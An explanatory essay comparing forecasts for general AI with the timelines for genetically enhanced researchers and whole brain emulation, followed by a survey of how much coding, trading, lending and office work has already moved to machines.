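In its August forecast, the AI Futures Project relied less on horizons because nobody knows what horizon would qualify an AI as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Its preferred method uses u, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programming. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need u to reach 20. On those estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His rough lower bound for u, from a METR study, was 1.04. Starting from that value, u would need 8.9 doublings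 of u − 1 to reach 20, which gives a date of spring 2030, still before the child's third birthday.

The best case for a much later date comes from real work. Naam thinks benchmarks overstate task lengths at some companies by up to 41 times, but that alone would add only 5.4 doublings, or two to three years. Slower growth would delay the date far more. In the rough fit to the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers delegate, the 50% horizon reached 2.2 hours by autumn 2026 and was doubling every five months, so it would reach a work-year in late 2030. But the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16 in about seven months. At that pace it would not reach a work-year until about 2051, when the enhanced child would be 24.

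That second date is very fragile because it extrapolates 25 years from a change over seven months. Rounding in the two values could by itself move the date to 2045 or 2064. Still, it shows that for enhanced people to arrive in time, reliable work would have to remain far harder for AI than occasional success.

### Do slow forecasts leave room?

Someone who trusts the expert panel can reasonably say that enhanced people have a chance. Multiplying the panel's medians together gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance that it comes later or never. The chance of AGI rises to about 60% by 2065, when our researcher would be 38 and in mid-career.

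The panel's record on shorter-term questions is a reason to doubt its later dates. In the spring of 2026, its experts predicted that the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, and Naam puts the figure at 4 hours. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

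These errors remove one reason for preferring the later dates, which is that careful forecasters gave them. They don't prove that AGI will arrive before 2050, because a forecaster can underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right that the last abilities will take decades.

Even if AGI arrived late, enhanced people would have a smaller role than its date suggests, because machines would do more of the work every year while the children grew up, as the earlier milestones show. Selecting among five embryos would give the children only about five IQ points, or about half that after failed transfers, and this gain would arrive around 2050. Methods that might gain much more would take longer. If laboratories could repeat selection over several generations of cells by 2035, the first people produced this way would begin research around 2059. If editing many variants at once takes until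 2055, as Visscher and colleagues' estimate of three decades implies, the first researchers it produced would start around 2079.

### Stopping the machines until the children grow up

A long halt to AI would let genetically enhanced people grow up before machines outpaced them. Advocates of human intelligence amplification, which means making people smarter by genetic or other means, argue for using such a halt to raise people who could solve problems that today's researchers can't. They mainly have in mind the problem of making sure that machines much smarter than people do what people want. The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI.

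The argument is coherent, but the pause would have to be very long. A five-year pause would move an Automated Coder due in mid-2028 to mid-2033, when the child would be about six. The first table shows that the pause would have to last about 22 years for that child to start work before the milestone, and longer for the child to achieve anything. For people produced by large-scale editing, it would have to last about half a century. The pause would have to cover chips and algorithms as well as the training of large models. Otherwise developers could catch up quickly once it ended, and some of the time gained would be lost.

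Advocates can treat enhancement as insurance without assuming that a halt will happen. If strong methods would take 40 or 50 years without extra effort, bringing them forward by ten years has value in any future where AI comes late. The size of that value depends on how likely those futures are. Even within the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 20% chance in August that there would be no Automated Coder by January 2035, though he has since moved towards earlier dates because of the November evidence. On the expert panel's figures, a late arrival is considerably more likely.

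Critics reply that the same money could go directly into making AI safe, which would help whether AI came early or late. A safe and capable AI could then speed up work on genetic enhancement. Faster progress in genetics wouldn't help the enhanced people overtake the AI, since their children would still need two decades to grow up. But a society could have both technologies without raising the smarter generation first.

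### Advancing together, or hastening the end

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who has worked on the genetics of cognitive ability, thinks it is a mistake to consider either technology alone. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he describes a loop in which better minds invent better machine learning, which finds better ways to improve DNA, which produces better minds. He expects enhanced humans to drive change for the next hundred years, though they may eventually be surpassed. His example is the computer, which owed a great deal to a few exceptional people such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann.

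Hsu's schedule depended on AI progressing slowly. He thought human-level machines would probably arrive later than around 2050, the date predicted in one poll, because nature had needed billions of years of trial and error to produce intelligence. He also found it hard to imagine how builders could systematically improve machines they didn't understand. Since then, companies have greatly improved AI models by adding data and computing power, though they understand rather little of how the models work inside.

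The time people take to grow up would also slow the loop. Machine learning might improve a polygenic score within months, but the resulting people would need more than 20 years before they could help improve AI. Hsu expected direct editing to have begun by 2050, so the first edited people to become researchers would start work around 2073. If the forecasts are right, AI would by then have passed every milestone in the table except the automation of all occupations. The two technologies could advance together only if AI progress stalled for a generation or depended on insights that only enhanced people could supply.

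Hsu also expected ethical concerns to slow work on machines once they had minds of their own, since rebooting a sentient being is unlike rebooting an operating system. Current rules restrict genetic enhancement more than work on machines. Most countries with relevant laws prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos, and opinion would have to change greatly before machines were protected as strictly.

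Nick Bostrom, by contrast, thinks enhancing people would lead machines to overtake them sooner, but he still wants a more competent humanity in charge when that happens. In The Conversation, he called enhancing people first perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, though he had no strong view on when it would arrive.

On most of the dates in the table, enhanced people would still be too young to hasten the arrival of general AI or supervise it. Even if general AI came late, they would probably hasten it only slightly. Under favourable assumptions, if every American couple using IVF selected for intelligence, the number of children in each year's births with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 8%. By 2060, people born since 2027 would make up roughly a quarter of working-age researchers, so the increase among all working-age researchers would be about 2%. Bostrom's argument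 is much stronger for large gains in intelligence, but those would arrive too late for most of these forecasts.

### Keeping pace and giving directions

The case for enhancement looks better if the aim is to direct machines well, since a person needn't think as fast as a machine to decide what it should be used for. Many of the most important decisions, such as whether to let a system run a power grid, arise rarely and can be made slowly, and slightly better judgement could prevent a very serious mistake. If selection became common enough to raise a whole generation's average IQ by several points, voters and officials would benefit as well as scientists.

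Intelligence and wisdom are different things, however. Today's genetic scores predict performance on short reasoning tests, but little about patience, honesty or willingness to admit error. An unusually intelligent person with bad aims could also do more harm. About 450,000 Americans should already have an IQ above 145, while embryo selection at present rates of IVF would add around 400 a year. More of those already alive could be appointed to make decisions about AI within months. Bostrom paired genetic engineering with new institutions to improve collective wisdom, and those institutions could start work long before 2050.

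People who run governments and large companies are also usually older than people who start research. The child born in 2027 would turn 45 in 2072. That is far too late to guide the arrival of AGI if it comes before mid-century, but the need for guidance doesn't end then. If people can still overrule machines in 2072, a slightly wiser generation could make better use of that power. Those who want enhancement to help should therefore care at least as much about whether people keep that power as about how soon the children grow up.

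## Can a human brain be run on a computer, and how soon?

Genetic enhancement can help only people who are not yet born, but living people might hope to continue their lives on computers. That would require whole brain emulation, a faithful computer model of a particular brain. Nobody has faithfully emulated any animal yet, not even a worm with 302 neurons. Specialists expect the first human emulation within a few decades, while neuroscientists in general expect it in about a century. Most forecasts put AGI earlier than either date.

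### From a preserved brain to a running one

Emulating a brain is harder than imitating its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If it were asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory where the original brain had stored it or report that there was none.

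The usual plan for building an emulation has six steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. Cut it into very thin slices and image them under a microscope.
3. Trace every neuron through the images and find its synapses with other neurons.
4. Infer how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds to its inputs.
5. Run the resulting model on a computer, connected to a robotic or simulated body.
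6. Compare its activity and behaviour with records of the living original.

Preservation is probably the most advanced step. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a pig's brain with its synapses apparently intact. For imaging, most laboratories use electron microscopes, which show the shape of each neuron but little of the chemistry that determines how its synapses behave. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue up to about twenty times. Ordinary light microscopes can then show synapses, and coloured labels can mark particular proteins.

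Tracing produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. To turn the map into a working model and test it, researchers also need recordings from the living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually at 1 to 30 images a second, which is often too slow to catch individual nerve signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record a whole human brain neuron by neuron, so researchers would have to infer how most human neurons behave.

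### A generic brain or a particular person

A computer could run a model of a human brain without anyone having been uploaded. Researchers could combine data from many donors into a model of a typical human brain, which might be very useful for testing drugs but would have nobody's memories. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, was a composite of this kind, pieced together from several animals. Maps of single worms later showed that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

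An upload needs the wiring of one individual's brain, since most neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored there. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, about 70% of whom agreed that memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that researchers could in theory extract memories from a brain preserved with present techniques.

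Uploads would also be harder to test than generic models, which researchers can compare with any number of living brains. Scanning destroys the brain, so the makers of an upload could check it only against records from before the scan and the memories of people who knew the original. If they later found that they had failed to label an important protein, they might have no way to recover the missing information. Even a successful test would not show whether the upload was conscious or was the same person.

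### The worm and the fly

Scientists mapped the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* forty years ago, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles. It wriggles towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag, but it doesn't reproduce the worm's other behaviour, such as learning which smells mean food.

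The worm's brain is hard to simulate partly because its neurons also communicate outside their synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. When researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others in the head, the signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict. Data are also scarce. A neural network trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict their brain activity for up to about 20 seconds, and extending that period roughly ninefold would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

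The fruit fly has a much larger brain, but its wiring has proved a better guide to some of its behaviour. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by treating each neuron as a leaky container that fills with charge. In simplified form, its voltage V follows

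τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I,

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how fast charge leaks away and I is the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

wᵢⱼ = W × nᵢⱼ × sᵢ,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them and sᵢ is +1 if neuron i excites others or −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single number for the whole brain. The researchers set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

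With only that one number adjusted, the model matched 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and antenna grooming. This is impressive evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function. But the tests covered two well-studied circuits, and the model left out learning, direct electrical connections between neurons and most chemical signalling. Its neurons also stay silent until stimulated, unlike many in a real fly.

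In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. The company said it had uploaded a fruit fly. Троицкий вариант, a Russian science newspaper, traced the parts to earlier work: the FlyWire map, Shiu's model, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and an open-source virtual body moving in a physics simulator. Eon's own work was joining them in a loop, so that the body's senses drove the neurons, the neurons moved the body, and the movement changed what the body sensed.

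The weak point is the connection between brain and body. The FlyWire map doesn't include the muscles or legs, so Eon's engineers had to devise a partly trained system to turn the firing of neurons into forces at the joints. By mid-October 2026 the company had published technical notes but no peer-reviewed paper. Shiu, now Eon's chief engineer, is also a co-author of the 2025 report.

A few weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike walk proves little. They connected a network based on the worm's connectome to the same kind of virtual fly body, and trained a small extra network to translate between the two. The result walked like a fly, although worms have no legs and the fly uses more neurons to control its legs than the worm has in total. Eon's fly may mean more, since its brain model at least comes from a fly, but the experiment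 shows that the test has to be whether the model predicts something new, such as what a fly will do when a chosen neuron is switched off.

### Scaling up to mice and people

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The table shows how quickly the mapped share of the brain falls as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapse-level map | Large-scale model |
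|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | whole nervous system | 136 neurons, crawls towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | about 127,000 neurons, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons |

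The models in the last two rows are large because computers are powerful, even though the maps behind them are sparse. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team estimated the connections from atlases of cell types and brain regions, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse. The simulation is therefore a model of a typical mouse cortex and contains no individual mouse's memories.

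The human model came from Fudan University in China. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the 2025 report's project lead, explains that the researchers inferred the model's wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Like the Fugaku mouse, the model is still not an upload, because each point in the scan covered a block of tissue three millimetres across. The researchers also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. On about 14,000 graphics chips, the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

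Mapping a real human connectome would be an industrial-scale project. At current speeds, it would take about 30,000 electron microscopes a decade to image one brain. At a resolution of ten nanometres, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, between an eighth and a sixth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Compression could shrink them by a factor of up to 128, which would make them small enough to store in the largest data centres.

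People also have to correct the software's tracing errors. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. In 2025 Google researchers reported that an AI system, PATHFINDER, sped up this work 84-fold on high-quality mouse images. Even with the same gain, a human brain would take about 1.8 million person-years, so the software would have to improve much more.

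The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen quickly, though, from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report, projects about $1 by 2030. At slightly more than $1 per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $100 billion.

A 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging and correction for a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the work would take up to 17 years. The project lead now thinks $100 million and five years would be enough. His estimate depends on combining PATHFINDER with expansion microscopy and protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, which nobody has yet done for a whole mouse brain.

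### Why a frozen map could not learn

Even a perfect connectome records the synapses at only a single moment. In a living brain, learning changes the strength of synapses within minutes or hours, and over days some synapses disappear and new ones grow. A model with fixed synapses could hold a thought for a few seconds while its neurons kept one another active, but it couldn't form lasting memories.

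Henry Molaison, an American, had a similar problem after an operation in 1953 removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He kept many older memories and could hold a conversation, but he soon forgot it. A frozen emulation would be worse off, because it could not learn new movements with practice, as Molaison still could.

To learn as the original person did, an emulation needs the rules by which synapses change. One well-known rule depends on timing. If the sending neuron fires a time t before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by

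Δw = A × e^(−t/τ),

where A sets the size of the change and τ is typically about 20 thousandths of a second. If the sending neuron fires second, the synapse weakens. Researchers worked out such rules largely by stimulating cultured cells and slices of brain tissue. In a living brain, the change also depends on dopamine and other chemicals, on sleep, and on which proteins the neuron is making.

Present methods cannot measure all this in a whole brain. A rule describes how a synapse changes over time, but electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it can image each synapse only once. Microscopes that work in living mice can resolve cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain.

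Small mistakes in the rules could build up. If a rule strengthened some synapses by 0.1% too much every day, they would be 44% too strong after a year and about 38 times too strong after ten. Real brains have mechanisms that limit such drift, but the emulation would need accurate versions of them. Chemistry also affects behaviour without any rewiring. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and the neuroscientist Eve Marder showed in crustaceans that one small circuit can produce different rhythms depending on the chemicals around it. An upload with the right wiring but slightly wrong chemistry might behave like the original person on an unfamiliar drug.

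One reason for optimism is that the rules are probably much the same in everyone, so researchers would have to discover them only once, whereas each person's wiring needs its own scan. Another is that knowing the wiring narrows down what is unknown. In a model of the fly's visual system, researchers fixed the measured connections and trained the missing values on detecting motion. The model then predicted the activity of real neurons and agreed with about 25 independent studies. That approach worked because the researchers knew what the circuit was for, and nobody could write down a comparable task for a whole human brain.

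### What an hour of emulation would cost

If researchers solved all of these problems, one human emulation would run at about the speed of a living brain on 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, according to an informal 2026 estimate that its author worked on with an AI model and posted on an online forum. The limit is memory, because the chips must hold the state of every synapse even while most are idle.

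The 2025 report allows a rough check. It allots 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory to each mouse neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, or 16,000 to 32,000 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. This fits the forum estimate, but that estimate took its main inputs from the same report's data, so the agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic.

Two inputs, the number of synapses and the amount of calculation, are less certain. The estimate assumes 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron, while the essay in Asimov Press implies 3,000 to 6,000. If the essay is right, an emulation would need 1.5 to 3 times as much memory. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take about 14 billion billion operations a second, at least 40 times what the report's figure for mouse neurons would imply for a human brain. The forum author avoids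 most of this calculation by assuming that software updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Smaller simulations already work that way, but nobody has shown that it would work efficiently across thousands of chips. Without this method, an emulation might need as many as a million chips.

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or $80 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. If C is the hourly cost and w an hourly wage, the price has to halve

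n = log₂(C / w)

times before the emulation costs no more than the employee. For a highly paid professional at $200 an hour, n is 7.6.

| Chips | Cost per hour | Halvings to reach $200 | Halvings to reach $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 13.3 | 15.3 |

If the price halved every two years, 20,000 chips would cost the same as the professional after about 15 years and the same as a $50-an-hour employee after about 19, in the early to mid-2040s. The relevant price is that of fast memory, which could fall more slowly than the price of calculation. Even so, running costs would probably fall to the level of wages before anyone had a human emulation to run, so missing knowledge is the larger obstacle. An upload would also compete with AI systems, and the chips for one emulation could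 instead run hundreds or thousands of copies of a large AI model.

### Which would arrive first?

Forecasts for emulation vary as widely as those for AGI. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish could take three to eight years, and put a human emulation a few decades away. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, co-written by the institute's Anton Arkhipov, similarly projects that brains with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars.

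The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were much more cautious. Their median dates for emulating a brain were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The specialists could therefore emulate a fly's brain more than a decade before the typical neuroscientist expects a worm's to be emulated.

The specialists know the new methods better, but they also chose this field and want funders to support it. Their dates depend on money that has not arrived, and fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The worm's history supports later dates, because researchers have had its wiring since 1986, though many of the tools for recording and stimulating its neurons are much newer. Human brain emulation seems more likely to arrive after 2050 than before, unless AI transforms the research.

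AI might well do that, because it will probably come first. The median dates for AGI in the forecasts discussed earlier run from the late 2020s to 2050, and even the latest median, for machines able to automate every occupation, is 2098. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave another reason to expect AI first. Research towards emulation would reveal some of the brain's methods before anyone could copy a whole brain, and AI developers could use those methods straight away.

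The forum author argues that AI much more capable than people could then reduce the remaining work to a year or somewhat more. Such systems could trace neurons without human help, design better experiments and write faster simulations, but several steps would still take time:

- Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study learning.
- Researchers would have to scan and emulate at least one mouse to find out whether they were collecting the right data.
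- Preparing a human brain for imaging would take several weeks.
- Imaging it in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, of a kind that does not yet exist at the required resolution.

A faster scan would need proportionally more microscopes, about four times as many to finish in three months. The forum author estimates that the whole process would take about six months if everything works the first time and the builders spend around $10 billion on equipment to speed up the final scan. Otherwise it could easily take more than a year. The estimate is useful as a lower limit, but it leaves little room for failure. Showing that an emulated mouse keeps its memories for a year means simulating a year of its life, which takes most of a year at close to normal speed. A cautious team would also want to succeed with monkeys before destroying a human brain. Several years seems a safer guess, even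 with superhuman help.

Emulation could still come first if governments stopped work on general AI but let brain research continue. The halt would have to last decades if the specialists' dates are right, and about a century if the surveyed neuroscientists' are. It would also slow emulation, because tracing neurons depends on better AI, so it would have to allow AI that can map a brain but not AI that can do a person's job. Without a halt, the first uploaded people would probably wake, if they woke at all, in a world where AI already did much of the thinking.

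## How much work has already moved to machines?

Work has been moving to computers for decades. AI now writes most of the new code at some leading technology companies, though a person usually checks it. Programs make a large share of the trades on financial markets, without a person checking each one. The change is much smaller elsewhere. In the spring of 2026, nearly four in five American firms still reported that they did not use AI.

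### Help, review and unreviewed decisions

A task can move to a machine partly or completely. In assisted work, for example, a clerk decides an insurance claim and uses software to summarise the documents. In reviewed work, the software decides and a clerk checks the decision before the insurer pays. In unreviewed work, the insurer pays or refuses the claim without anyone looking at it, though people still write the rules and hear complaints.

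Work can stop being properly reviewed without anyone deciding that it should. A clerk who approves 300 claims in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, too little time to read it properly. Official figures on review therefore tend to overstate how much people check.

### Who writes the code

Software is the best-documented case. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In April 2026, Google's chief executive put the share at 75% and said that engineers approve the code (Pichai, 2026, *Cloud Next ’26*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

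Both companies produced their own figures, and both sell AI coding tools. Pichai didn't define "AI-generated", so his figure may include lines that an engineer accepted from autocomplete. Anthropic counts lines merged into its production code. Its leaders have also claimed 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an early version of that claim.

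Estimates from outside the leading AI companies are lower. Fortune (2026) cites a study in Science that examined American Python functions on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and found that AI had written about 29% of them. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% for his company in April 2025.

Writing code is also only part of a developer's job, and people still decide what to build and whether the result is acceptable. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a separate analysis of its coding agent's users, Anthropic found that success depended on how well users understood the problem rather than on whether they had trained as programmers.

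### More code, but little more software

Earlier experiments on AI coding tools gave conflicting results, from developers finishing isolated tasks 56% faster to experienced developers working 19% slower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for more than two years. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

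The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with developers whose use had not changed in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect was a rise of 46%. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the true effect is uncertain. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, with no limits on AI spending. Its bill for the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

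The company coped with the extra code largely by having people review a smaller share of its code. The share of pull requests that any colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the number that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved most of the others they reviewed.

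Some of this code is therefore no longer reviewed, although the developer who submitted it may have read it. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the reversal rate wouldn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain in five years.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether more code leads to more finished software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The increases below are for developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

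| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating each stage of production as a mixture of what the previous stage supplies, X, and human effort, H. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output is

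Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If X and H both start at 1, doubling X raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of X raises it by no more than 26%. The gain is limited because someone still has to decide what the program should do, test it and judge whether it is ready. AI can loosen this limit by taking over some of those jobs too, as it has begun to do with review.

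Users have gained even less than the release figures suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the four large marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps had not risen in any of them. These data exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may be an important omission. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it with AI agents.

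### Trading, lending and web traffic

Trading moved from people to programs long before chatbots existed. These programs can read prices and send an order in less than a thousandth of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, reported that high-frequency trading was typically estimated at half of share volume or more. Haynes and Roberts (2015), economists at the American futures regulator, found an automated system on at least one side of almost 80% of trading in currency futures, but less than 40% in farm-product futures. Both figures are old, and the shares may be higher now.

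People still choose the trading strategies and set limits on losses, but they can't always step in quickly enough. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. American exchanges now automatically stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7% in a day.

Upstart, an American company that arranges loans online, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans went through with no employee involved. This is the company's own figure, and it covers a small part of the loan market.

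Programs also produce much of the traffic on the web. The security company Imperva estimated in 2025 that bots had produced 51% of web traffic in 2024, exceeding human traffic for the first time in a decade. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, put the share at around 30%. The two companies monitor different sites and identify bots differently. Neither figure measures how much work has moved to machines, because bot traffic can include tasks that people were never paid to do, such as fetching the same page thousands of times for a search engine.

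Electricity use has a similar weakness as a measure. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that their share would reach just under 3% by 2030. Much of that electricity powers storage, video and ordinary software rather than AI. Eight billion human brains use about 1,400 terawatt-hours of energy a year, but comparing the two totals doesn't show how thinking is divided between brains and chips.

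### What ordinary firms do with AI

Most firms have not moved much work to AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed gives just over 21% for the second quarter. Earlier figures are not comparable because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

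*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks. Among those that had used it to replace any tasks, 71% had replaced just a small number. Only about a tenth of the businesses contacted responded, so the exact percentages are less certain than a sample of 117,000 might suggest.

Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms use it, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. Workers also use AI without any formal decision by their employer. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that the share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%.

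*What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that article, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI had helped with. Someone could answer yes after using AI to check a paragraph's grammar or to write the whole report. The answers are good evidence that AI assists with these tasks, but they can't show how many tasks workers have handed over to it.

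McKinsey asked in its survey about AI agents, which are closer to doing the work themselves. Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because respondents were judging their own employers and McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI.

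Profits have changed less. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025, even though 80% said it had made them personally more productive. If an analyst finishes a report by noon instead of five o'clock but her manager still reads it on Friday, finishing early adds nothing to profit.

### Have people lost their jobs?

Employment records are an imperfect check on these surveys, because a firm can hand work to machines and keep its staff by producing more. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford University, examined American payroll records. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6 to 9%. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. In an August 2026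 update, the economists put employment in the young group 19% below that of its peers, but found no widespread displacement.

Other researchers looked for a general effect and found none. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found no sign that AI had affected American unemployment, and exposed workers were not leaving the labour force in greater numbers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use in 11 exposed occupations to official Danish records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%. Both studies predate the most capable agents, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

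Rising interest rates may also have contributed to the fall among young workers. American rates began to rise in March 2022, and employers were already advertising fewer software jobs before ChatGPT appeared that November. To address this, the Stanford economists compared age groups within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all its staff equally. This helps but doesn't fully rule out other causes, because a firm that is short of money often stops hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone.

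AI has probably reduced hiring for some junior jobs, which could happen with little change in total employment. Employers' reports are consistent with this. In the Census data, only 2% of firms report AI-related job cuts. When McKinsey surveyed employers in 2025, 32% of respondents expected cuts, but in its latest survey only 14% said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year, which is probably much too high, since the last forecast was more than double the reported result.

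### How far each sector has gone

| Area | Furthest common stage | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in shares and futures | Unreviewed decisions | Choose strategies and set limits |
| Code at leading AI companies | Reviewed work, some of it only lightly | Choose what to build and approve it |
| Office work in large firms | Assistance, with some agents | Make most decisions |
| Most small firms | No AI, or assistance | Nearly everything |
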